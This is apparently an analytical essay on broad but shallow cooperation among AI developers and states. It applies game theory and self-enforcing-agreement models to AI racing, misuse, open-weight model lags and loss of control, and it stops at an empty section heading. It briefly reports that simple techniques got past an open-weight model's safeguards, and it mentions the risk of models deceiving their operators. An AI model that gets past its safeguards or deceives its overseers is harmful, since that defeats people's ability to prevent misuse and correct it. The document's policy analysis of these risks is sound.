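# Broad but shallow cooperation among AI developers and states: how institutions can sustain it

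## What broad but thin cooperation is, and who would take part

In broad but thin cooperation, most of the parties that matter to a problem take part, but each accepts only modest duties. States tend to end up with it when they face a common danger but do not trust one another enough to give up much. Artificial intelligence (AI) is such a case. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models. Some of the harms people fear from those models, such as help with making a biological weapon or a system that its makers can no longer control, would cross borders. Reducing these dangers takes restraint or effort from many companies and states at once, and most of them are rivals.

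### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many of the relevant parties take part in an arrangement. If ten countries fish in the same sea, an agreement on catches is broad if nine of them sign it and narrow if only two do. Countries that don't fish there don't add to its breadth, because their signatures wouldn't reduce the catch.

Depth is how far an arrangement makes its members act differently from how they would have acted without it. A promise to catch no more than 100 tonnes of fish is shallow for a country that would have caught 90 anyway, and deep for one that would have caught 300. The idea comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, who applied it to treaties between states. Nobody can observe what members would have done without the arrangement, so Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation on the day of signing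 or projecting the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude. The choice can change how deep an arrangement appears. If companies already test their models more each year, a pledge to test ten percent more than today is an increase from the day of signing but may be no increase over the trend.

The same agreement can also be deep for one member and shallow for another. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, suspects that a single rating of an agreement's depth usually hides deeper duties for weak states than for strong ones, because strong states shape the terms. The reverse could happen in AI, where a cap on the largest training runs would greatly restrict a leading developer but would not affect what a country without large data centres does.

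Thin cooperation is shallow and needs little trust. In the fishing example, all ten countries might agree to publish their catches once a year and change nothing else. A member that suspects its neighbour of publishing false figures loses very little by staying in. Deeper agreements are harder to sustain, and Downs and colleagues show why with a model of two countries that lower their tariffs from 100 percent. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 percent holds if a cheater can expect two periods of retaliation, but a cut of about 37 percent holds only if the retaliation never ends, and no larger cut holds.

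A good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement does much. Downs and colleagues compare it to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. An agreement can also achieve a lot despite poor compliance, so *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* treats compliance and effectiveness as two separate scales. For example, a country that promises to halve its fish catch but cuts it by a third has not complied, yet it has done more to protect fish stocks than a country that keeps a promise to change nothing.

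### Depth is not legal force

Raustiala separates the question of whether an agreement is legally binding from the question of how deep it is. One of his examples is the 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia, which was binding but shallow because it wrote down nuclear cuts that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. Another is the Basel Accord of 1988, which set standards for how much capital banks should hold. The committee of bank supervisors behind it declared that its conclusions had no legal force, but the accord was deep because many countries rewrote their banking rules to match it.

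*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compared binding and non-binding efforts on North Sea pollution, air pollution and fisheries subsidies. States reached ambitious goals more easily in non-binding agreements, mostly because they had more freedom to choose who took part and which sectors to cover. Binding agreements were implemented better, partly because they had more thorough preparation and intrusive review of members' conduct. But states can also attach such review to non-binding agreements. Knowing that an AI commitment is voluntary therefore helps little in judging its depth, which depends on how much it requires beyond what the company or state would have done anyway.

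### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

How much an agreement has to do depends on what its members would choose if nobody enforced it. Two situations are common. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting (breaking a commitment, openly or in secret) whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. In an assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each party prefers to cooperate if the others will, and to defect if they will not.

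Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how a single race can take either form. Two countries are working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses a careful pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the careful one wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore changes a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

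Suppose, as an illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. With a shared cost of 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma (Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

| Shared cost of 1 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against an accelerating one. Country 2 reasons the same way, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. Raising the shared cost to 4 produces an assurance game:

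| Shared cost of 4 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now two careful countries have no reason to change, since accelerating alone would lower a country's payoff from 6 to 4. Two accelerating countries also have no reason to change, because slowing down alone would lower a country's payoff from 2 to 0.

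How much trust a country needs depends on the shared cost. If that cost is 4, the careful pace is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If it is 8, 25% is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* that the worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less certain each side needs to be of the other, so verification can be far from perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a party would defect even if it were sure the others would show restraint.

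When many parties share the benefit, the temptation is often to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. In the fishing example, the tenth country stays outside the agreement and catches the fish that the other nine have spared.

### Which game AI resembles

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios, classifies AI problems by their game-theoretic structure. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem, where it matters most that everyone makes the same choice.

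Researchers disagree only about how to classify the race. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say the same of the broader race to general intelligence. In their view, a state that took the dangers seriously would rather see nobody race than race alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic, describing a "suicide region" in which rivals race even though they expect to lose by it. It judges voluntary pauses unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But rivals can also race at a loss in an assurance game, so such racing does not prove that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 8 in the example above, two accelerating countries get −2 each, and neither will slow down alone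 because it would then get −4. If both were careful, each would get 6 and neither would want to accelerate.

Several models try to locate the point where one game turns into the other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay of August 2026, does it with the probability of disaster. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the probability has to pass 50 percent before mutual restraint becomes stable; if disaster is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. The fear of losing to a rival does not move this threshold, because it matters only if the rival builds. (It does raise the confidence that each side needs in the other.)

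Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a possibility that Abraham and colleagues rule out. They let the danger depend on how careful the winner was, so a state that pauses lowers the risk somewhat even while its rival races. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about the technology and a 15 percent chance of disaster if the winner raced, their formulas give an assurance game once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. When one state is well ahead, at some ratios the leader would pause and the laggard would race to overtake it.

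Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for companies, using a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. The firms race when risk is low, and racing is no longer stable when risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last.

Participants in a race may easily miss the danger. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play is the better choice in every round, and two unsafe players score more per round than two safe ones. Only the risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole race, can reverse this. Two safe players can expect 59 points in total, while two unsafe players can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety gives a higher expected score once the risk passes about 13 percent.

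All these thresholds depend on payoffs that the researchers chose, but real governments act on what they believe the payoffs to be. A government that thinks disaster very unlikely may be in a prisoner's dilemma while its more worried rival is in an assurance game. An unenforced agreement would then fail, because the worried government will expect the other to defect and will not want to hold back alone.

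### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are prominent American examples. Frontier developers can exercise restraint directly by slowing down, testing models before release or spending more on safety. They can also withhold what their unreleased models can do, which is what outsiders most need to know.

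Makers of open-weight models publish each model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. They can offer to test a model before publication or to withhold the weights of a dangerous one. Once they publish the weights, they have little left to bargain with, because nobody can recall the copies.

Chip and cloud suppliers sell the processors and rent out the data centres that large models need. They can refuse customers and are well placed to notice unusually large projects, but they would lose income if they refused or scrutinised customers too often.

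The United States and China matter more than any other states. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are mainly in these two countries, and others face a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. The US government can regulate American developers, and it has used export controls to keep key technology from competitors, so it can grant or refuse access to chips. The Chinese government has authority over Chinese developers and can encourage or restrict the release of their models abroad. An agreement that left out either country would fail to cover much of the conduct it needed to change.

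The European Union has less influence over frontier AI development, but it has a large market and a law, the AI Act of 2024, that companies must follow to sell there. It can grant or refuse access to that market, and other governments can adopt its rules.

Most states mainly use AI that others have built. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke explains that they still want a say because many fear becoming dependent on technology and rules they had no part in making. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also sees India, Brazil and Indonesia trying to influence the choices of others. User states can offer customers, reports of harm and the legitimacy of wide membership, and they can withhold their purchases and endorsement, but they cannot slow frontier development themselves. If the danger comes from the frontier,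 the number of user states that sign an agreement may therefore be a poor measure of its breadth.

### Why trust is shallow, and why nobody can simply compel

Commercial rivalry is the most obvious reason for distrust. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A company in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, hoping its competitors would slow down. Rivals therefore cannot learn much from the statements alone.

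The stakes between the United States and China are also military. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, each country would have to see the other's project as a threat to its own survival.

The parties also have difficulty seeing what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy as a delay before a company's new capabilities become visible. A longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes joint restraint harder to sustain. But an inspection that proves a state's compliance may also expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to defeat arms control for AI in general, because civilian and military uses look so alike. They are more hopeful about limiting superintelligence projects, whose enormous data centres would be hard to hide, though they concede that this could change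 if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less hardware.

Within its own country, a government can deal with some of this by law, for example by ordering every developer to run the same tests and fining any that refuse. No body has that power over governments. An ordinary contractual treaty binds only the states that consent to it, as *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* explains, so a state that dislikes a duty can stay out. The United Nations has universal membership, but Chatham House judges that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

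An agreement among these parties will last only if they find it worth keeping, and its design strongly affects whether they do. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each member to see that the others are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the design has to change the payoffs, for example by reserving some benefit for members that comply. Governments disagree about how large the risk is, and therefore about which game they are in, so an institution that supplied only information could leave some members with an incentive to cheat.

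## How the kind of danger decides how many parties are needed

Whether an agreement on AI needs to cover five companies or fifty depends on how the parties' separate efforts combine into a common result.

### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

Economists traditionally treated the supply of a public good, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it, as the sum of what each person contributes. In the fishing example, a tonne of fish spared by one country is as good as a tonne spared by another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. Sometimes the smallest contribution decides the result. If nine farmers build their stretches of a shared sea wall three metres high and a tenth builds only one metre high, a two-metre tide floods them all. In other cases, only the largest contribution counts. If ten countries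 each design a rocket to deflect an asteroid, the best rocket protects everyone and the other nine add nothing.

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett applies this division to states. One state or a small group can supply a "single best effort", but a weakest-link good depends on the states that contribute the least.

The rule also changes the temptation to free ride. The farmers are in an assurance game: if a farmer's neighbours have all built to three metres, the farmer has a strong reason to match them, because a low stretch would flood the farmer's own land too. With the asteroid, each country would prefer another to pay for the rocket. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn under each rule. As the theory predicts, they found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the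 best-effort rule.

But weakest-link cooperation is also fragile when the target is uncertain. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, asked groups to reach a target without telling them exactly where it lay. This uncertainty did more harm under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, since nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. AI developers are in a similar position, because nobody knows how much caution is enough.

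### Where AI problems belong

Misuse of widely available models is mostly a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can pick whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released a model with similar strengths. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no such interest, also found that safeguards were barely an obstacle when it tested two earlier open-weight models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading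 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

A careless developer matters here only if its model is capable enough to be dangerous. Twenty companies with weak models could drop every safeguard without giving a serious attacker much help.

Loss of control of a frontier system is harder to classify, because any developer able to build such a system could cause the disaster. If each developer runs a small and separate risk, the total risk is very nearly the sum of those risks, and it hardly matters which developer reduces its share. If one developer is far more reckless than the rest, it becomes a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends mainly on that developer.

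Safety research comes closest to a best-effort problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators, it can publish the method and everyone can use it. Getting every developer to apply the method is a weakest-link problem again. Incident warnings are like research because the first company to notice a new kind of failure can alert all the others. But measuring how often such failures happen takes reports from many companies, and each report adds a little.

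A few willing companies can start sharing research and warnings without waiting for the rest. But they can't prevent misuse on their own for long if another capable developer releases a model without safeguards.

### Twenty developers

The number of dangerous parties can greatly affect the total risk. Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of a year without a disaster is 0.98^20, or about 66.8%, so the chance of at least one is about 33.2%.

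Two agreements are on offer. In a thin one, fifteen developers, including the five leaders, each cut their risk to 0.2%. In a deep one, only the five leaders take part, but each cuts its risk to 0.02%. The yearly risk that remains depends on who is able to cause the disaster:

| | All twenty can cause it | Only the five leaders can |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 33.2% | 9.6% |
| Thin agreement of fifteen | 12.3% | 1.0% |
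| Deep agreement of five | 26.2% | 0.1% |

When all twenty are dangerous, the deep agreement achieves little because the fifteen outsiders alone create a risk of 26.1%, however safe the five leaders become. The wide agreement would do just as well if each of its fifteen members cut its risk by only a third. Recruiting two more members on the thin terms would lower the total risk to 9.0%, while making the existing fifteen perfectly safe would lower it only to 9.6%.

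When only the five leaders are dangerous, only their participation matters. If all five join, the deep agreement leaves a tenth of the risk that the thin one does. But if one stays out, the deep agreement leaves a risk of 2.1%, twice what the thin one leaves with all five.

When risks are unequal, which developers sign can matter more than how many. If nineteen developers each run a 0.2% risk and the twentieth runs a 20% risk, the total risk is 23.0%. Perfect safety among the nineteen would lower it only to 20%, so an agreement without the twentieth would be nearly useless, even if all the others signed.

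The example takes membership as given, whereas economists' coalition models predict who would choose to join. It also assumes that developers behave the same way no matter how many rivals they have, which is doubtful if they are racing.

### How racing changes what developers do

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

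A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* is 1, the team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own.

Consider first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

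*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this figure is above 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

Adding teams makes this equilibrium more dangerous. Each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own poor precautions, but it still gets the same advantage from cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

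| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak may take large risks to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. That safety level equals the leader's advantage in capability divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

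However, more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If capabilities range from 0 to 8, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, if enmity is low and capability matters little.

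This result may not apply to monitoring an agreement, because the information in the model is about who is ahead. The model has no agreement that teams could check their rivals are keeping, and each team chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh, whose model lets firms respond to each other over time, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. A sensible compromise may be to let rivals check each other's precautions while revealing as little as possible about their progress.

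The results also depend on the assumptions that there is a single winner, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. If customers prefer safer AI, or if safety research also makes AI more useful, a developer gains less by neglecting safety. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so extra teams add danger only through competitive pressure. In the twenty-developer example, they add danger because each is another possible source of accidents. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, both effects apply, and the model omits the second.

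### Evolutionary models and their critics

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best choice. In evolutionary models, teams instead copy whatever has worked well for others. In *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), unsafe teams work *v* times as fast as safe ones but lose their gains with probability *p*. When the prize is very large, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe conduct tends to spread only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

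If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, teams drift towards unsafe work even though they would all be better off working safely, and this is where an agreement helps most. Above 78%, safe conduct tends to spread without an agreement. Below 33%, the gains from speed outweigh the losses, so a rule forcing every team to work safely would make them worse off.

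The last result depends on the unsafe team alone bearing the loss. A disaster that also harmed rivals and the public could justify caution even if it were much less likely. Copying is also a doubtful model of how frontier developers behave. There are only a few of them, and an unsafe one may look successful until the disaster, when it could be too late for the others to learn from it.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worry instead that describing AI development as a race, whether in models or in general talk, may encourage the participants to cut corners, even if they weren't racing before. This is a reason not to treat the models as a forecast, though it doesn't show that their logic is wrong.

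### How long a small group is enough

A small group can control a dangerous ability only until others acquire it. A useful measure of how long the group has is the lag between the leading models and open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in its *Open-weight models* listing for October 2025.

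The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates longer lags. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to a proprietary model from the previous December.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so public scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

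AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best proprietary ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the figure in its title for GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since July, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a proprietary model from June, on three simulated networks.

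Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months, counted from the day a proprietary model became public. Its developer may have had the ability for some time before that, so the period in which only a few companies have a dangerous ability may be longer. Outsiders can't use the time before release to prepare, however.

Which agreement is better can depend heavily on the lag. Suppose in the twenty-developer example only the five leaders have the dangerous ability on 1 January, and the other fifteen acquire it four months later. If the risks are spread evenly over time, the deep agreement of five leaves an 18.4% risk of disaster over the year, and the thin agreement of fifteen leaves 8.7%. The deep agreement leaves less risk that year only if the others take more than eleven months to catch up.

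Defenders can make the followers less dangerous by preparing during the lag, which is why AISI calls it a preparation time. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But users aren't protected from a flaw until they receive the repair. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

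A pause by the leaders alone faces the same time limit. At their present pace, the followers would catch up within months, and the leaders would then have to bring them into the agreement or accept losing their lead. Catching up might take longer if the followers rely on the leaders' models to train their own, since a pause would slow them down too. Governments also try to keep followers behind for longer by restricting exports of advanced chips.

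## Why wider membership often brings weaker commitments

Companies and states choose whether to join an agreement, and its terms affect their choice. Strict terms make membership more burdensome, while those that stay out still benefit from much of what the members achieve. Negotiators who want more parties to join are therefore tempted to ask less of them.

Economists study this choice with models of self-enforcing agreements. An agreement is self-enforcing if, with no outside authority to compel anyone, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two such models. In both, an agreement achieves little more than having none when many countries share the resource.

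### Why an ambitious agreement stays small

A simple version of the model has twenty identical parties. Each decides how much effort to put into something that benefits them all, such as safety research that everyone can use. If *q* is a party's own effort and *Q* is the total effort of all twenty, the party's payoff is

*Q* − *q*²/2.

Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every party, whoever makes it. The party that makes it also loses something, and loses more with each additional unit than with the last. A party that thinks only of itself stops at an effort of 1, because beyond that it would lose more than it gained from any extra effort. Without an agreement, the 20 parties therefore make a total effort of 20, and each gets a net benefit of 19.5.

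Members of an agreement choose the effort that is best for them as a group. In a group of *k* members, an extra unit of effort is worth *k* to the group, so each member raises its effort to *k*. If all twenty joined, each would contribute 20, for a total of 400, and each would get 200, about ten times as much as without an agreement.

But such an agreement wouldn't last. If one party left and went back to an effort of 1, the other nineteen would each drop only from 20 to 19, since their group would be one smaller. The total would still be 362, and the party that left would get 361.5. Smaller groups are more stable:

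| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 361.5 |

In the model, members stay in a group if they would do equally well by leaving. This is the case in a group of three, but in a group of four each member would do better by leaving. The largest stable agreement therefore has three members and produces a total effort of 26, only 6 more than the parties would make without it.

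When a party leaves a group of *k*, its own effort falls from *k* to 1 and each of the others reduces its effort by 1, so total effort falls by 2(*k* − 1). The party saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. For a group of three, the fall in total effort and the saving are both 4. For a group of four, total effort falls by 6 and the party saves 7.5, and the gap widens as *k* increases.

Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) shows that the limit of three stays the same however large the benefit or cost of a unit of effort, because a higher benefit increases the rewards for staying and leaving in the same proportion. The limit does depend on the shape of the costs and benefits. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) used payoffs that rise in a straight line and found that the number of countries able to sustain cooperation varies by problem, from fewer than three to at least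 200. But it also found that agreements could keep every country in only when there was little to gain from cooperating.

### Asking members for less

Many real agreements have far more than three members. One explanation, from *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008), is that members settle for modest targets. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) had already worked through the basic case, in which members act on only a share *a* of their joint benefit, so each contributes *a* × *k* instead of *k*. Outsiders still contribute 1.

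With twenty parties, a member of a group of *k* gets *ak*² + (20 − *k*) − *a*²*k*²/2. If it leaves, it gets *a*(*k* − 1)² + (21 − *k*) − 1/2. Subtracting the second from the first shows that it will stay if

*a*(2*k* − 1) − *a*²*k*²/2 ≥ 1/2.

The first term comes from the effort that the group would lose if the member left, and the second is the cost of the member's own effort. Halving *a* halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter. Leaving therefore becomes less attractive as the terms become more modest, and the group can grow:

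| Terms | Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 20 | – | 19.5 |
| *a* = 1 | 3 | 3 | 26 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| *a* = 0.18 | 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 65.5 | – |
| Full cooperation (unstable) | 20 | 20 | 400 | 200 | – |

A share of 0.18 is close to the largest at which all twenty members will stay. The resulting agreement achieves nearly three times as much as the ambitious one, but less than a fifth of what full cooperation would.

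Members of the modest agreement also work slightly harder than the three members of the ambitious one. They act on a smaller share of the joint benefit, but the benefit is larger because there are more of them. The modest agreement therefore changes what each member does at least as much as the ambitious one, and it is shallow only compared with what twenty parties could do if they trusted one another completely. No stable agreement in this model can get more than about 3.7 units of effort from a member, whatever its terms.

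Lowering ambition helps only while it attracts new members. If the original three halved their ambition and nobody joined them, the total would fall from 26 to 21.5. Once all twenty have joined, lowering ambition further only reduces the total. With a share of 0.1, everyone would stay, but the total would be only 40. Finus therefore recommends lowering ambition until membership reaches its maximum and no further.

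Small concessions may also fail to attract new members. Suppose the ambitious agreement of three already exists and each outsider gets 25.5 by free riding. Lowering the share *a* to 0.79 would make a group of four stable, but each member would get only 23.6, so no outsider would join. Finus finds that *a* has to fall to about 0.65, where a group of five is stable and each member gets 26. The three original members also gain from this, so they have good reason to offer it.

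### From Kyoto to Paris

Harstad uses the same reasoning to compare two climate agreements. Negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission cuts for particular countries, and only 37 accepted them. Canada, one of the 37, withdrew in 2011. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country decide its own contribution, and 195 have signed it. A country that writes its own pledge will probably give less weight to other countries' interests, which has a similar effect to lowering *a*.

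In Harstad's version, a member counts its own benefit in full and gives every other member's benefit a weight of *w*. It will stay in a group of up to 1 + 2/*w* members. All twenty parties in the example would stay if *w* were about 0.105, and their total effort would be 60. That is less than the 72 in Finus's version but more than twice what the ambitious agreement achieves.

The comparison with Kyoto and Paris fits the model but hardly tests it. There are only two agreements, as Harstad acknowledges, and technology and politics changed in the eighteen years between them.

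Harstad also explains that the ambitious agreement can achieve more when some countries are committed to taking part whatever the terms. Members of the European Union, for instance, can't easily drop out of a treaty that the rest of the Union has joined. If eight of the twenty parties were committed in this way, they could adopt the ambitious terms without losing a member. Each would contribute 8, and with the twelve outsiders they would reach a total of 76, slightly more than the modest agreement of twenty. However, each of the eight would be worse off, getting 44 instead of the 65.5 it could have had in the modest agreement.

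Broad agreements also work better when there are few parties. With five parties instead of twenty, all five will stay if they act on 65% of their joint benefit, which gives a total effort of 16.25 out of a possible 25. This is encouraging for AI if only a handful of developers can cause the harm in question, though it would be less so as others caught up.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The model treats all parties as identical, but AI developers are not. If one company's research is worth as much as that of ten others combined, an agreement gains nothing by attracting the ten and losing the one. The model also adds everyone's efforts together, which suits a risk that each developer contributes to separately but not a weakest-link problem, where free riding is less tempting.

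Nobody in the model penalises a party for leaving. Suppose instead that all twenty cooperated fully and threatened to go back to an effort of 1 if anyone left. A party that left would then get 19.5 instead of 200, so the threat would keep everyone in if they believed it. But the remaining nineteen would get 181.5 each if they continued to cooperate, and only 19.5 if they carried out the threat. Barrett's second model, in which the agreement repeats indefinitely, therefore allows only punishments that the members would not want to renegotiate afterwards. His *Consensus Treaties* later used a repeated game to study the same trade-off between depth and breadth. Members might also penalise outsiders by restricting trade with them.

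Finally, everyone can see everyone else's effort. This matters because the others cut back when a party leaves openly, but not when it cheats in secret. In the modest agreement of twenty, a member that left would get 65.48 instead of 65.52. If it stayed and secretly reduced its effort from 3.6 to 1, it would get 68.9. The agreement is therefore stable against open departures but would unravel if members could cheat unseen. Harstad points out more generally that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, since a cheat benefits from the others' efforts until they find out.

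### What a clean compliance record can hide

If members could see one another's efforts, the modest agreement of twenty would have a perfect record of membership and compliance, yet the total would be 72 when 400 was possible. Downs and colleagues distrust this kind of record, especially when a treaty has no strong enforcement.

Downs and colleagues give the example of an environmental plan for the Mediterranean. They say the negotiators won everyone's agreement by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out any means of enforcement. Pollution then increased. Countries broke even some of the weak rules that applied in the region, including a European Union ban on long drift nets, so asking for little does not guarantee compliance.

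About 150 countries signed each of the 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity. Membership this wide raises the question of whether such treaties achieve full cooperation or just record what countries would have done without them. The question appears in a text from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.

The opposing "managerial" school holds that states usually intend to comply but often fail because they lack money or skills, so help and negotiation work better than punishment. On this view, a good compliance record could reflect good management.

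### When members can accept different duties

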